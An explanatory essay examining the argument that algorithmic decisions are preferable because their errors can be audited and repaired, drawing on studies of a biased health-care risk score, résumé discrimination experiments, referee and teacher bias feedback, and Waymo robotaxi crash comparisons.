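# Whether algorithmic decisions are preferable to human ones because their errors can be found and repaired

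## The argument from repair and the objection from compassion

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person or situation that a computer procedure produces, whether or not a human can change it. Lenders use such procedures to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and some courts to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The procedure may be a formula that somebody wrote, but often it is a machine-learning model, a program that computes its formula from records of past cases.

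The familiar case for such systems is that people decide badly. They are inconsistent, they take mental shortcuts, and they hold prejudices they do not know about. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument", and reply that the failings of people do not show that machines are better. As a point of logic that is plainly right. But some economists and lawyers make a different argument, which can allow that a machine is as bad as the people it replaces, or worse, on the day it starts work. Their claim is about what happens afterwards. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, put it in a newspaper column. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give the longer legal version (the colleagues are Mullainathan himself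 and the lawyer Cass Sunstein). In steps, it runs like this:

1. An auditor can measure a machine's errors by running the system again, on as many cases as she likes.
2. She can trace the errors to a cause, usually somebody's choice of data or of target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict.
3. One change to the system then corrects every later decision.
4. Human errors are hard to measure, hard to trace and hard to change.
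5. So, other things equal, decisions should pass from people to algorithms.

The first three steps describe how somebody could find and repair an algorithm's errors, but the conclusion holds only if somebody does. Most of the dispute is about whether that happens.

### Finding an error and its cause

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but they argue that it is still transparent because an auditor with access can run it. The auditor can feed in an applicant's file, change one entry, feed it in again, and learn whether this applicant would have got the job with a high-school diploma.

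Nobody can do that with a hiring manager, who may lie about her reasons or not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people help a stranger less often when others are nearby. The experimenters asked their subjects about this in every way they could think of, and the subjects kept denying that the bystanders had made any difference.

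Mullainathan helped to expose racial bias both in hiring managers and in a health-care algorithm, and he found the algorithm's bias easier to study. The study of managers took months of faxing invented résumés to employers, and it produced an average that could not show whether any particular firm had discriminated. The study of the algorithm was a statistical analysis of patient records, which needed "neither stealth nor resourcefulness".

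Kleinberg and colleagues trace errors by separating two programs that people usually speak of as one. The *screener* takes an applicant's details and returns a score. The *trainer* builds the screener from past cases. People choose which past cases the trainer gets, which details about each case it gets, and which outcome it should learn to predict. Once they have made these choices and set the training procedure, the screener follows more or less mechanically. If its scores are skewed, an auditor should look for the cause in those human choices, each of which leaves evidence that can be examined.

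Much of the trouble comes from the choice of target variable. Suppose a police force wants a model that finds "good officers". The training algorithm needs a numerical measure of that quality. If the measure is arrests, the model will favour recruits who are likely to make arrests, whatever their rapport with the neighbourhood. In a talk earlier the same year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), Mullainathan applied this to a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned as sexist. Going by news reports, he said, the tool predicted what recruiters would do with a résumé, so it learned the bias of the recruiters, who remained in place after Amazon scrapped it.

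An appendix to the legal paper puts the tracing into algebra. Let *f* be an applicant's true productivity and *g* the measure of it that the designer chose. Let *r* be the reduced record that the system sees in place of the whole person, *h* the rule that would score people from that record, and *t* the estimate of *h* that training actually yields. Write D(·) for the gap between the average of a quantity in an advantaged group and its average in a disadvantaged one. Then the gap in the scores is

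D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

On the right, D(f) is the difference that exists before anyone builds a model. The bracketed terms after it are what the choice of measure, the choice of inputs, and the training procedure each add. The equation is true because its terms cancel, so all the information it gives comes from what those terms represent. It also contains *f*, which the designer cannot observe, so it is better read as a list of places to search than as a formula an auditor could fill in with numbers.

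### What has to be in place

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They want firms to store the training data, the chosen outcome and the screener, and to let outsiders experiment with them. Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and says the United States had no such regulation when he wrote. Neither he nor Kleinberg and colleagues treat the cost of these safeguards as prohibitive, because financial markets already keep records on this scale.

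Seven years later, some of this exists in some places. Colorado passed a law on automated decisions in May 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Developers must describe the categories of their training data to the firms that use their systems, and both must keep compliance records for three years, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This falls well short of what the economists had in mind, because an auditor cannot re-run a trainer without the data itself.

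Even perfect records would not reveal every error. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. Re-running the system therefore shows whom it refuses but not directly which refusals were mistakes, and those are the errors that matter to the applicant. Finding them requires an accident or experiment in which similar applicants received loans.

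Repair can also stall after someone has found the cause of an error. A public agency that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to pay for an update, so the old model keeps scoring new people. Or a better model may need information, such as race, that a court might well forbid it to use. In a simulation of college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues held the share of admitted students with weak college grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of the class when the model did not use race and 19% when it did, because test scores and other school records predicted college results differently for Black and white students.

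### How long the repair can take

An invented example shows how much hangs on speed. An office decides 1,000 cases a month for 24 months. People get 4% of them wrong, which makes 960 errors. A machine gets 6% wrong until somebody repairs it at the end of month *t*, and 2% wrong from then on. Its errors come to

60t + 20(24 − t) = 480 + 40t

If the machine is repaired at the end of month 6, it makes 720 errors, well below the human total. If it is repaired at month 12, the two totals are equal. With a later repair it makes more errors than the people it replaced would have, and with no repair it makes 1,440, or 50% more.

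More generally, if people err at rate *h*, the machine at rate *m* before repair and *r* after it, and the system runs for *T* months, the machine wins only if

t < T × (h − r) / (m − r)

The longer a system stays in use, the later its repair can come. If the fix lowers the machine's error rate only to 3%, the deadline moves from month 12 to month 8. The example also favors the machine by assuming that people's error rate stays at 4% for two years. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that bias does most damage where decisions have no structure, which suggests that an office could improve its staff's decisions somewhat by structuring them. If the staff's error rate dropped to 3% after a year, they would make 840 errors over the two years, and the machine would need its repair before month 9. Mullainathan's evidence that people resist change is that training against implicit bias has a modest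 effect at best, but this evidence covers only one remedy.

### Correlated error

Error totals don't show who is harmed. Suppose that the errors in the invented office are all wrongful refusals, and that its officials err independently of one another. An applicant who is wrongly refused can apply again, and a different official will get it wrong only 4% of the time, but the machine will give the same file the same answer every time. This is called correlated error, because one system decides all similar cases and repeats the same mistake in each. Solove and Matsumi think it makes algorithmic bias worse than human bias of the same size, since inconsistent human decisions at least let some people through.

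The problem grows when many firms share a system. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines a systemic failure as a case in which every decision-maker fails the same individual, and measures it by dividing the observed rate of such cases by the rate one would expect. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved something less obvious. Even when a shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each firm taken alone, its adoption by all of them can lower the quality of their decisions taken together. Buying from different vendors may not help much. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested language models on choices between job candidates. Where two strong models both erred and neither could abstain, their wrong answers matched more than 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. (When the models could abstain, the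 matches fell below chance.)

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Hedden and Raghavan, the latter a co-author of that earlier proof, defends the shared algorithm against part of this charge. The paper points out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work however many algorithms the firms use, and a shared system changes which ten. It may also make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since the outcomes depend on one ranking.

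That reply works for jobs. It looks weaker for credit or insurance, where a firm may accept everyone above some threshold, with no fixed number of places. There, a shared mistake can shut out people whom a second opinion would have let in. Still, the uniformity that harms these applicants also supports the argument from repair, because sixty errors a month of the same kind are easier to notice than forty scattered ones, and a single change can end them.

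### Failures that everyone sees and failures that nobody sees

Errors are not always noticed, though. In a Bloomberg View column of April 2018, which she announced on her blog in *I don’t care about self-driving car ethics* (2018), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that when a driverless car kills someone, the death makes headlines, the company's value drops, and its engineers come under pressure to fix the fault. She worried more about the algorithms that decide who gets a job or a credit card, and at what price, because a person wrongly refused by one will usually never learn why, or that there was a mistake at all. She wrote that these failures could be getting worse "and we wouldn't know it". People could not appeal and often got no feedback, and outsiders would have trouble investigating without a subpoena.

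In the invented office, this is a claim about *t*. Publicity makes *t* small for a car, but nothing reduces it for a credit model, so the case that matters may be the one with 1,440 errors. O'Neil had already described such a case in a talk at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, in which teachers lost jobs or tenure over scores from a secret formula and hardly anyone noticed because each loss happened to one person at a time.

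Colorado's law will help a little with this. A firm whose system makes a decision that harms a consumer will have to describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. But a consumer who learns that a machine took part in a refusal still won't know whether the refusal was wrong. To find out, she would have to compare her case with many others, and only the firm holds those. O'Neil now does such comparisons for a living. Her auditing firm and nonprofit supply statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies, according to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026).

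### Repair and redress

Suppose the office finds and repairs its fault at the end of month 6. The machine has made 240 fewer errors than the humans, but it has still decided 360 cases wrongly in those six months, and the repair does nothing for any of them. Repair lowers the rate of error in later decisions, whereas redress corrects a wrong decision or compensates the person who suffered it. Mullainathan's essay is only about repair. He reports a prototype that would remove the health-care algorithm's bias, and many health systems that took up an offer of help, but he does not discuss the separate question of what was owed to the patients already passed over.

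Lawmakers have lately paid more attention to redress. California's rules, also in force from January 2027, require a business either to let people opt out of an automated decision or to let them appeal to a human who can overturn it (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The rules make some exceptions, including for hiring tools that only assess ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado lets people correct false facts about themselves, but not scores or predictions. It grants human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

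An office can provide redress without repair, or the reverse. A clerk who reverses one bad refusal a day and tells nobody gives those applicants redress but leaves the underlying fault uncorrected. But appeals are also a cheap source of information about errors if somebody counts them, so an office that abolishes appeals to save money may be lengthening its *t*.

### The objection from compassion

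A man who missed a deadline because his wife is ill can explain this to the official who refused him, and the official may make an exception. In its simplest form, the objection from compassion is that when a machine decides, nobody is there to be moved by his explanation. The objection concerns discretion, the authority to depart from a rule in a particular case, and compassion, which here means being moved by someone's hardship to treat them more gently than the rule requires.

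Solove and Matsumi argue that emotion can improve a decision as well as spoil it, because it makes the decider aware of what is at stake for someone. In their view, good deciders are mostly consistent but make "swerves for special cases", which machines do badly. They add that jurists have disagreed since antiquity over whether to apply rules rigidly or to make exceptions out of compassion or justice (theories of mercy divide on much the same point), so no measure of accuracy can settle whether a human or a machine decides better.

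How much this weakens the argument from repair depends on what the man loses. If he loses a lenient outcome, a designer could in principle write leniency into the system, and its absence becomes another fault to repair. A language model can already read his letter and recommend an extension. If he loses the chance to be heard by someone who could be moved, no repair will restore it. In his talk, Mullainathan confined the argument to decisions that depend on predicting one measurable outcome. He called parole a terrible use for algorithms because the risk of a new crime is only a small part of what matters in a parole decision. Many decisions in which people plead for mercy resemble parole more than credit scoring.

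Compassion also affects the comparison, because an audit that scores decisions against the rule will count every merciful exception as a human error. Suppose that in the invented office a quarter of the people's errors, ten cases a month, were exceptions that the office would approve of on reflection. The true human rate is then 3%, or 720 errors over the two years. The machine applied the rule in those ten cases, so its rate rises by a point, to 7% before repair and 3% after, and its total becomes 720 + 40t. Ten cases in a thousand are therefore enough to reverse the result, since the machine can now at best tie, and only if the repair comes before the first case. The correction can also go the other way. The authority that lets an official be gentler than the rule also lets him be harsher, and an audit may pass as correct some decisions in which a decent official would have made an exception.

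## Racial bias in hiring managers and in a health-care algorithm

The argument from repair relies heavily on two studies, from 2004 and 2019, that Mullainathan contrasts in his column. Later research suggests that the bias of the hiring managers in the first study may be easier to correct than he allowed, and that the repair of the health-care algorithm in the second is harder to confirm than one would hope.

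### The résumé experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago Sunday newspapers. The jobs were in sales, office administration and customer service. To make the résumés believable, the researchers started from real ones on job-search websites, removed the names, and replaced the schools and employers with local ones. They then sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group.

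The researchers answered most job advertisements with four résumés, two strong and two weak. One of each, chosen at random, got a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other two got distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers chose the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and tested them on people in public places in Chicago, dropping Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, although the birth records did show them to be distinctively Black. They then counted callbacks from employers who wanted an interview, most of which came by voicemail.

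| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% |

Applicants with white-sounding names could expect one callback for about every ten applications, compared with one for about every fifteen for applicants with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, they must have caused the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience would. The gap was no smaller among employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers."

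The results for single advertisements show why the experiment could not identify which employers discriminated. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody. In 111 cases the employer favoured the white applicants, and in 46 the Black applicants. If no employer had cared about names, those two counts should have been about equal, so the gap is strong evidence that some did. But an employer who phoned Emily and not Lakisha may have wanted only one interview and taken the first decent résumé in the pile. If all 46 cases favouring Black applicants were luck of this kind, luck should have produced about as many cases favouring white applicants. About 40% of the 111 employers would then not have discriminated, and nothing in the results would distinguish them from those who did.

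Bertrand and Mullainathan also could not trace the bias to a cause. The gap in callbacks widened for better résumés, whereas one might expect it to narrow if employers had been using names as a rough guide to skills they could not see. The researchers conclude that existing economic theories of discrimination explain their results poorly. They note that they measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work.

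### How predicting cost produced a racial bias

The later study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), had a subject that was much easier to examine. It analysed a commercial risk score that large American health systems and insurers use to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals ration them. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th percentile.

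Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the algorithm's inputs and outputs, the target variable the manufacturer had chosen, and how sick the patients turned out to be. They stress that outsiders almost never get all of this information.

The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest need for care. Databases do not record need, so the manufacturer trained its model to predict how much a patient's care would cost, which insurers do record. The inputs were the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race.

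The bias follows from the choice to predict cost. Black patients in the data cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons are that poor patients struggle to reach a doctor even when they have insurance, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will score a Black patient lower than an equally sick white one. If a cut-off on that score decides who qualifies, some white patients who qualify will be healthier than some Black patients who don't. This can happen without a programming mistake, and predicting cost more accurately would not prevent it.

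Obermeyer and colleagues state their test for bias as an equation. If *R* is the score and *Y* is some outcome, the score is unbiased for that outcome when

E[*Y* | *R*, white] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

White and Black patients with the same score should on average have the same outcome. Their costs were roughly equal. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But their numbers of chronic illnesses differed much more. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

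Somebody could therefore inspect the algorithm carefully and find nothing wrong. This is roughly what happened when the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. An auditor can re-run an algorithm repeatedly and still miss the fault if she compares its scores with the wrong outcome. The oldest scores in the study date from 2013 and the paper came out in October 2019, so the faulty algorithm had probably been in use for about six years before the public heard of the problem.

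To measure the harm, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the group marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that sorts patients by the illnesses they actually had in the year the score was supposed to predict. No algorithm could have known those in advance, so the figure doesn't show what a repaired algorithm would achieve. Three models that the researchers trained themselves are a better guide. All three used the same data and method and left out race, so only the target variable differed. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

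| Target variable | Black share of group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target variable nearly doubled the number of Black patients selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, since the group chosen for its illnesses accounted for about a quarter less of the total spending. A buyer who cares mainly about costs could reasonably prefer the old model, and that might affect whether a vendor ships the new one.

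The hospital's doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected for the score's errors, but they did little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. This supports Mullainathan's low opinion of human judgment, although the doctors were working from a misleading score, and enrolment also depended on other factors, such as which practice a patient attended.

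### From prototype to product

The researchers then took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its national data. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried replacing the model's target variable with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

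This is strong evidence that one change can remove most of a bias. The change was small, the cause of the bias was understood, and the researchers could measure the effect before any patient received a new score. But the change was made in a prototype, which did not itself benefit patients. Beyond that, Obermeyer and colleagues describe only an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and a goal of including the improvements in a future version.

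On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. In the letter, quoted by Government Technology, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", which was not in dispute. The company added that the score was only one of many things that should guide the choice of patients, and that the most important was the doctor's own knowledge of them. The study's enrolment figures suggest that this safeguard had very little effect.

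Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, made a better point in the company's defence. She told Fierce Healthcare that the study had looked at the algorithm's use in a single medical centre, and that good practice elsewhere was to combine several kinds of information. Doing so could reduce the bias's effect on enrolment in other hospitals, but the score itself would still be biased, and the manufacturer had found that bias in its own national data.

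None of these accounts shows a repaired product in use. They do not establish whether New York got the proof it asked for, whether hospitals moved to a new version, or whether anyone independent of the manufacturer and the research team checked the result. Mullainathan's column mentions health systems that accepted the team's help, but that is not a measured fall in bias. In the example of the invented office, a successful prototype does not change *t* until someone installs it.

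A later paper, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, reports that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models already in use are biased, which may be one reason such questions are hard to answer. It also cites studies of models that predict deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks, all of which performed worse for poorer groups. Those models predict medical events rather than spending, so replacing cost as the target variable will not fix every biased medical score.

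### Finding the firms that discriminate

The argument from repair also depends on people being hard to inspect and hard to change. Much of the difficulty of inspection in 2004 came from the size of the sample. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), ran a résumé experiment designed to avoid this problem. They chose 108 Fortune 500 companies and applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, with every job in a different county. For each job, they sent up to four pairs of applications, each pair having one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They sent more than 83,000 applications in all, with up to 1,000 going to a single firm.

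A rough calculation shows why they needed so many. Employers in this experiment contacted about 24% of applicants. If a firm receives 500 applications of each kind, and one treats them as independent, the standard error of the gap that a researcher would measure at that firm is about

√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. (Comparing applicants for the same job should reduce this somewhat.) In the 2004 experiment, with two applications of each kind and a callback rate of about 8%, the same formula gives 27 points for a single advertisement. No real difference between Emily and Lakisha at one employer would have been visible through that much noise.

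Averaged over all 108 firms, a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. This gap is proportionally far smaller than the one in 2004, perhaps because very large companies are less biased than other employers. Discrimination varied widely among the firms, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and his co-authors then listed firms that discriminate, using a method that keeps the expected share of wrongly listed firms to 5% or less. The 23 firms on the list, about one of which should be a mistake, accounted for almost 40% of the lost contacts.

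Having a central personnel office may reduce the gap, which was much smaller at firms that phoned applicants from only a few numbers, a sign of such an office. The gap varied little with which outside software ran a firm's hiring website, so screening algorithms probably do not explain why some firms were worse than others.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) turned the results into grades for 97 of the firms. Two firms get different grades only if the evidence is strong enough, which when comparing a single pair means at least 80% confidence about which is worse. When it accounted for each firm's industry, this method produced four grades. The five firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants an estimated 22% more often than Black applicants, while the eleven with the best grade showed very little bias. The grades are expected to put about 5% of all pairs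 of firms in the wrong order.

So researchers can identify discriminating employers with reasonable confidence, though this takes far more effort than analysing one hospital's records. The method identifies companies but not individual managers, which limits its use for repair. It is also unclear whether such statistics would be enough to win a discrimination case. The 2023 paper withheld the firms' names until after peer review. Kline and colleagues hoped that publishing them might work faster than the regulators, since many firms still do not comply with the law after paying a fine. Their hope assumes that exposure changes employers' behaviour, and there is some evidence on this from other professions.

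### Telling people about their own bias

In May 2007 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about racial bias among referees in the National Basketball Association. It reported a study of the seasons from 1991 to 2002, which found that players were called for 0.18 more fouls per 48 minutes, or about 4% more, when the whole crew was of another race than when it was of their own. The story spread to television and talk radio, and stars such as LeBron James commented on it.

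Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, used the publicity as a natural experiment. They found a bias of 0.23 fouls in the four seasons before the publicity, which the original study had not covered, and none in the four seasons after it (their estimate was −0.0002).

They then looked for other explanations. League officials said nobody had spoken to the referees about the study or changed their training or incentives. The share of games with racially mixed crews had not risen sharply. The referees who left had been no more biased than the ones who stayed. Pope and colleagues therefore think it most likely that individual referees learned about their bias and changed how they made decisions.

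The evidence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They had no comparison group, and the change between the two periods is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for the later seasons has a standard error of 0.089, so the data are consistent with a remaining bias of up to about 0.17 fouls, nearly as large as the bias in the original study. The bias probably shrank, but it is less certain that it disappeared.

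Even so, the case weakens the claim that human bias is hidden by nature. Basketball keeps a public record of every player's fouls and of who refereed each game, and that record was enough for two economists to find a bias that the referees may not have known they had. Algorithms are easy to inspect partly because they leave records, and an employer can keep records of people's decisions too. But the bias had lasted for at least sixteen seasons, in front of a large audience, before newspapers reported it.

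Pope and his co-authors left open whether private feedback would work as well. *Revealing Stereotypes*, by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, gives a partial answer from a randomised experiment in Italian middle schools. Teachers took an Implicit Association Test, which asks people to sort words quickly and measures whether they are slower when, for example, immigrant names share a side of the screen with words like "smart". About two-thirds of the teachers showed a moderate to strong association between immigrants and bad qualities.

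The main experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 schools. The researchers offered all the teachers their own results by email, and more than 80% accepted. In half of the schools, chosen at random, the results arrived shortly before the teachers set their January grades, and in the other half shortly after. The offer of early results reduced the grade gap between native and immigrant students by 0.35 points on a scale from 3 to 10, and lowered an immigrant student's chance of a failing grade by about six percentage points. These effects are much larger than one would expect from Mullainathan's low estimate of implicit-bias training.

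In a second, online experiment, 179 teachers received a general warning about bias, and about half of them also learned their own score. Three weeks later they graded ten short tests under invented names. On average, learning their score made no difference to how they graded tests with immigrant names. But teachers with strong stereotypes ignored the general warning and responded to their own score, especially if it was worse than they had expected. This may help explain why standard training disappoints, since the people who most need to change may assume it is about someone else.

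The findings about teachers also warrant caution. The association test is noisy, and teachers' scores on two versions of it, one with boys' names and one with girls', correlated at only 0.28. The teachers also narrowed the gap partly by giving native students grades about 0.15 points lower.

The teachers may have overcorrected. In earlier years, immigrant students had received year-end grades roughly 0.1 points below those of native students with the same standardised test results. Alesina and colleagues warn against comparing that gap directly with the effect on January grades, because teachers are much more willing to fail students in January. They therefore also converted the effect to the year-end scale, where it was still 0.23 points, about twice the gap. In the health-care study, the researchers could measure how much bias remained with the new target variable and adjust the variable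 before anyone used it. Emailing teachers doesn't allow that kind of control, although this email did change real students' grades.

Nobody knows how long the change lasted. The teachers in the comparison group received their own results within two weeks of the January grades, so by June there was no untreated group to compare with.

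## Robotaxi crashes compared with human crashes

Driving ought to be one of the easier places to compare people with machines, because a crash is harder to overlook than a biased grade and American states keep databases of the crashes that police record. Even so, most of the work in the best independent comparison so far went into making human and robotaxi crashes comparable. That study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared human drivers with the driverless taxis of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published it in July 2026.

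### Which crashes count

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. The study used reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when the rule covered almost any physical contact. One crash report was for a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

Human drivers report much less. They generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report the crash even then. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those that injured someone.

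The researchers therefore had to discard most of the robotaxi reports. They started with 1,692 records, but these included updates and duplicates and covered only 977 separate incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also removed two that had too little text to judge, leaving 736 incidents.

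They then read the description of each incident and, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and corporate owner, asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" The answer was always yes if an airbag had gone off, and usually no if somebody had complained of pain but left the scene. The researchers kept the doubtful cases, which biases the comparison against the automated cars, and counted 159 crashes, or 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, and in 64 of those 89 the car had no human driver.

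The result depends heavily on this filter. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would give Waymo a crash rate nearly twice the human one. With the filter, its rate is about a third of the human one. Teoh and colleagues say that the filter is a matter of judgment. But Waymo would match the human rate only if they had wrongly set aside about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they excluded. That seems unlikely, because across all companies only 16% of the excluded incidents had any sign of police involvement.

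### Working out the rates

Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles without a driver in the study period, so their rate was

64 / 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go. Human drivers had 901,525 crashes in 221,992 million miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

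| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and 3% in the paper because of rounding. It means very little, because one crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate there 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

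Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often, but this made little difference to the overall comparison. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The gap in San Francisco may be smaller partly because the human figure there includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco itself.

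The gap was wider for crashes that injured somebody. Waymo had 14, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Some of this reduction has nothing to do with good driving, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and so had no occupants who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk may still be a benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that they may add traffic, since Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving without passengers than Uber and Lyft drivers do. Another seven Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no recorded injuries. If all seven hurt someone, the reduction falls to about 72%.

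Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes during the study. This is weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers, because fatal crashes are rare for people too. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and about a third of the time there would be none by chance.

### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026, Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June, with Atlanta added as a fifth city. Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers implies (about 3 instead of 58), 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

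Waymo's 82% and the IIHS figure of 81% come from very different inputs, though they are nearly equal. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, two and a half times the IIHS rate. It adds an allowance for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, its human benchmark is 6.71, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo also counts its own crashes more strictly, including any in which somebody alleged an injury, which raises its cars' rate to 0.67.

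Waymo's 0.67 is still 55% lower than the IIHS rate of 1.49 for people, a deliberately harsh comparison because the IIHS rate includes neither of Waymo's adjustments. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than people on these streets therefore seems secure, but the exact percentage depends a good deal on whose benchmark is used.

The result may not hold beyond those streets. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Neither comparison covers freeways. California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock, according to the notes for the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026). Waymo's published tables have separate rows for crashes with pedestrians and with cyclists, which is hard to reconcile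 with the accusation by critics mentioned in the same notes that Waymo leaves those crashes out. The critics' other complaint, that the figures rely on outdated configurations of the car, has more merit, because a running total mixes results from the current software with results from software the cars ran years ago.

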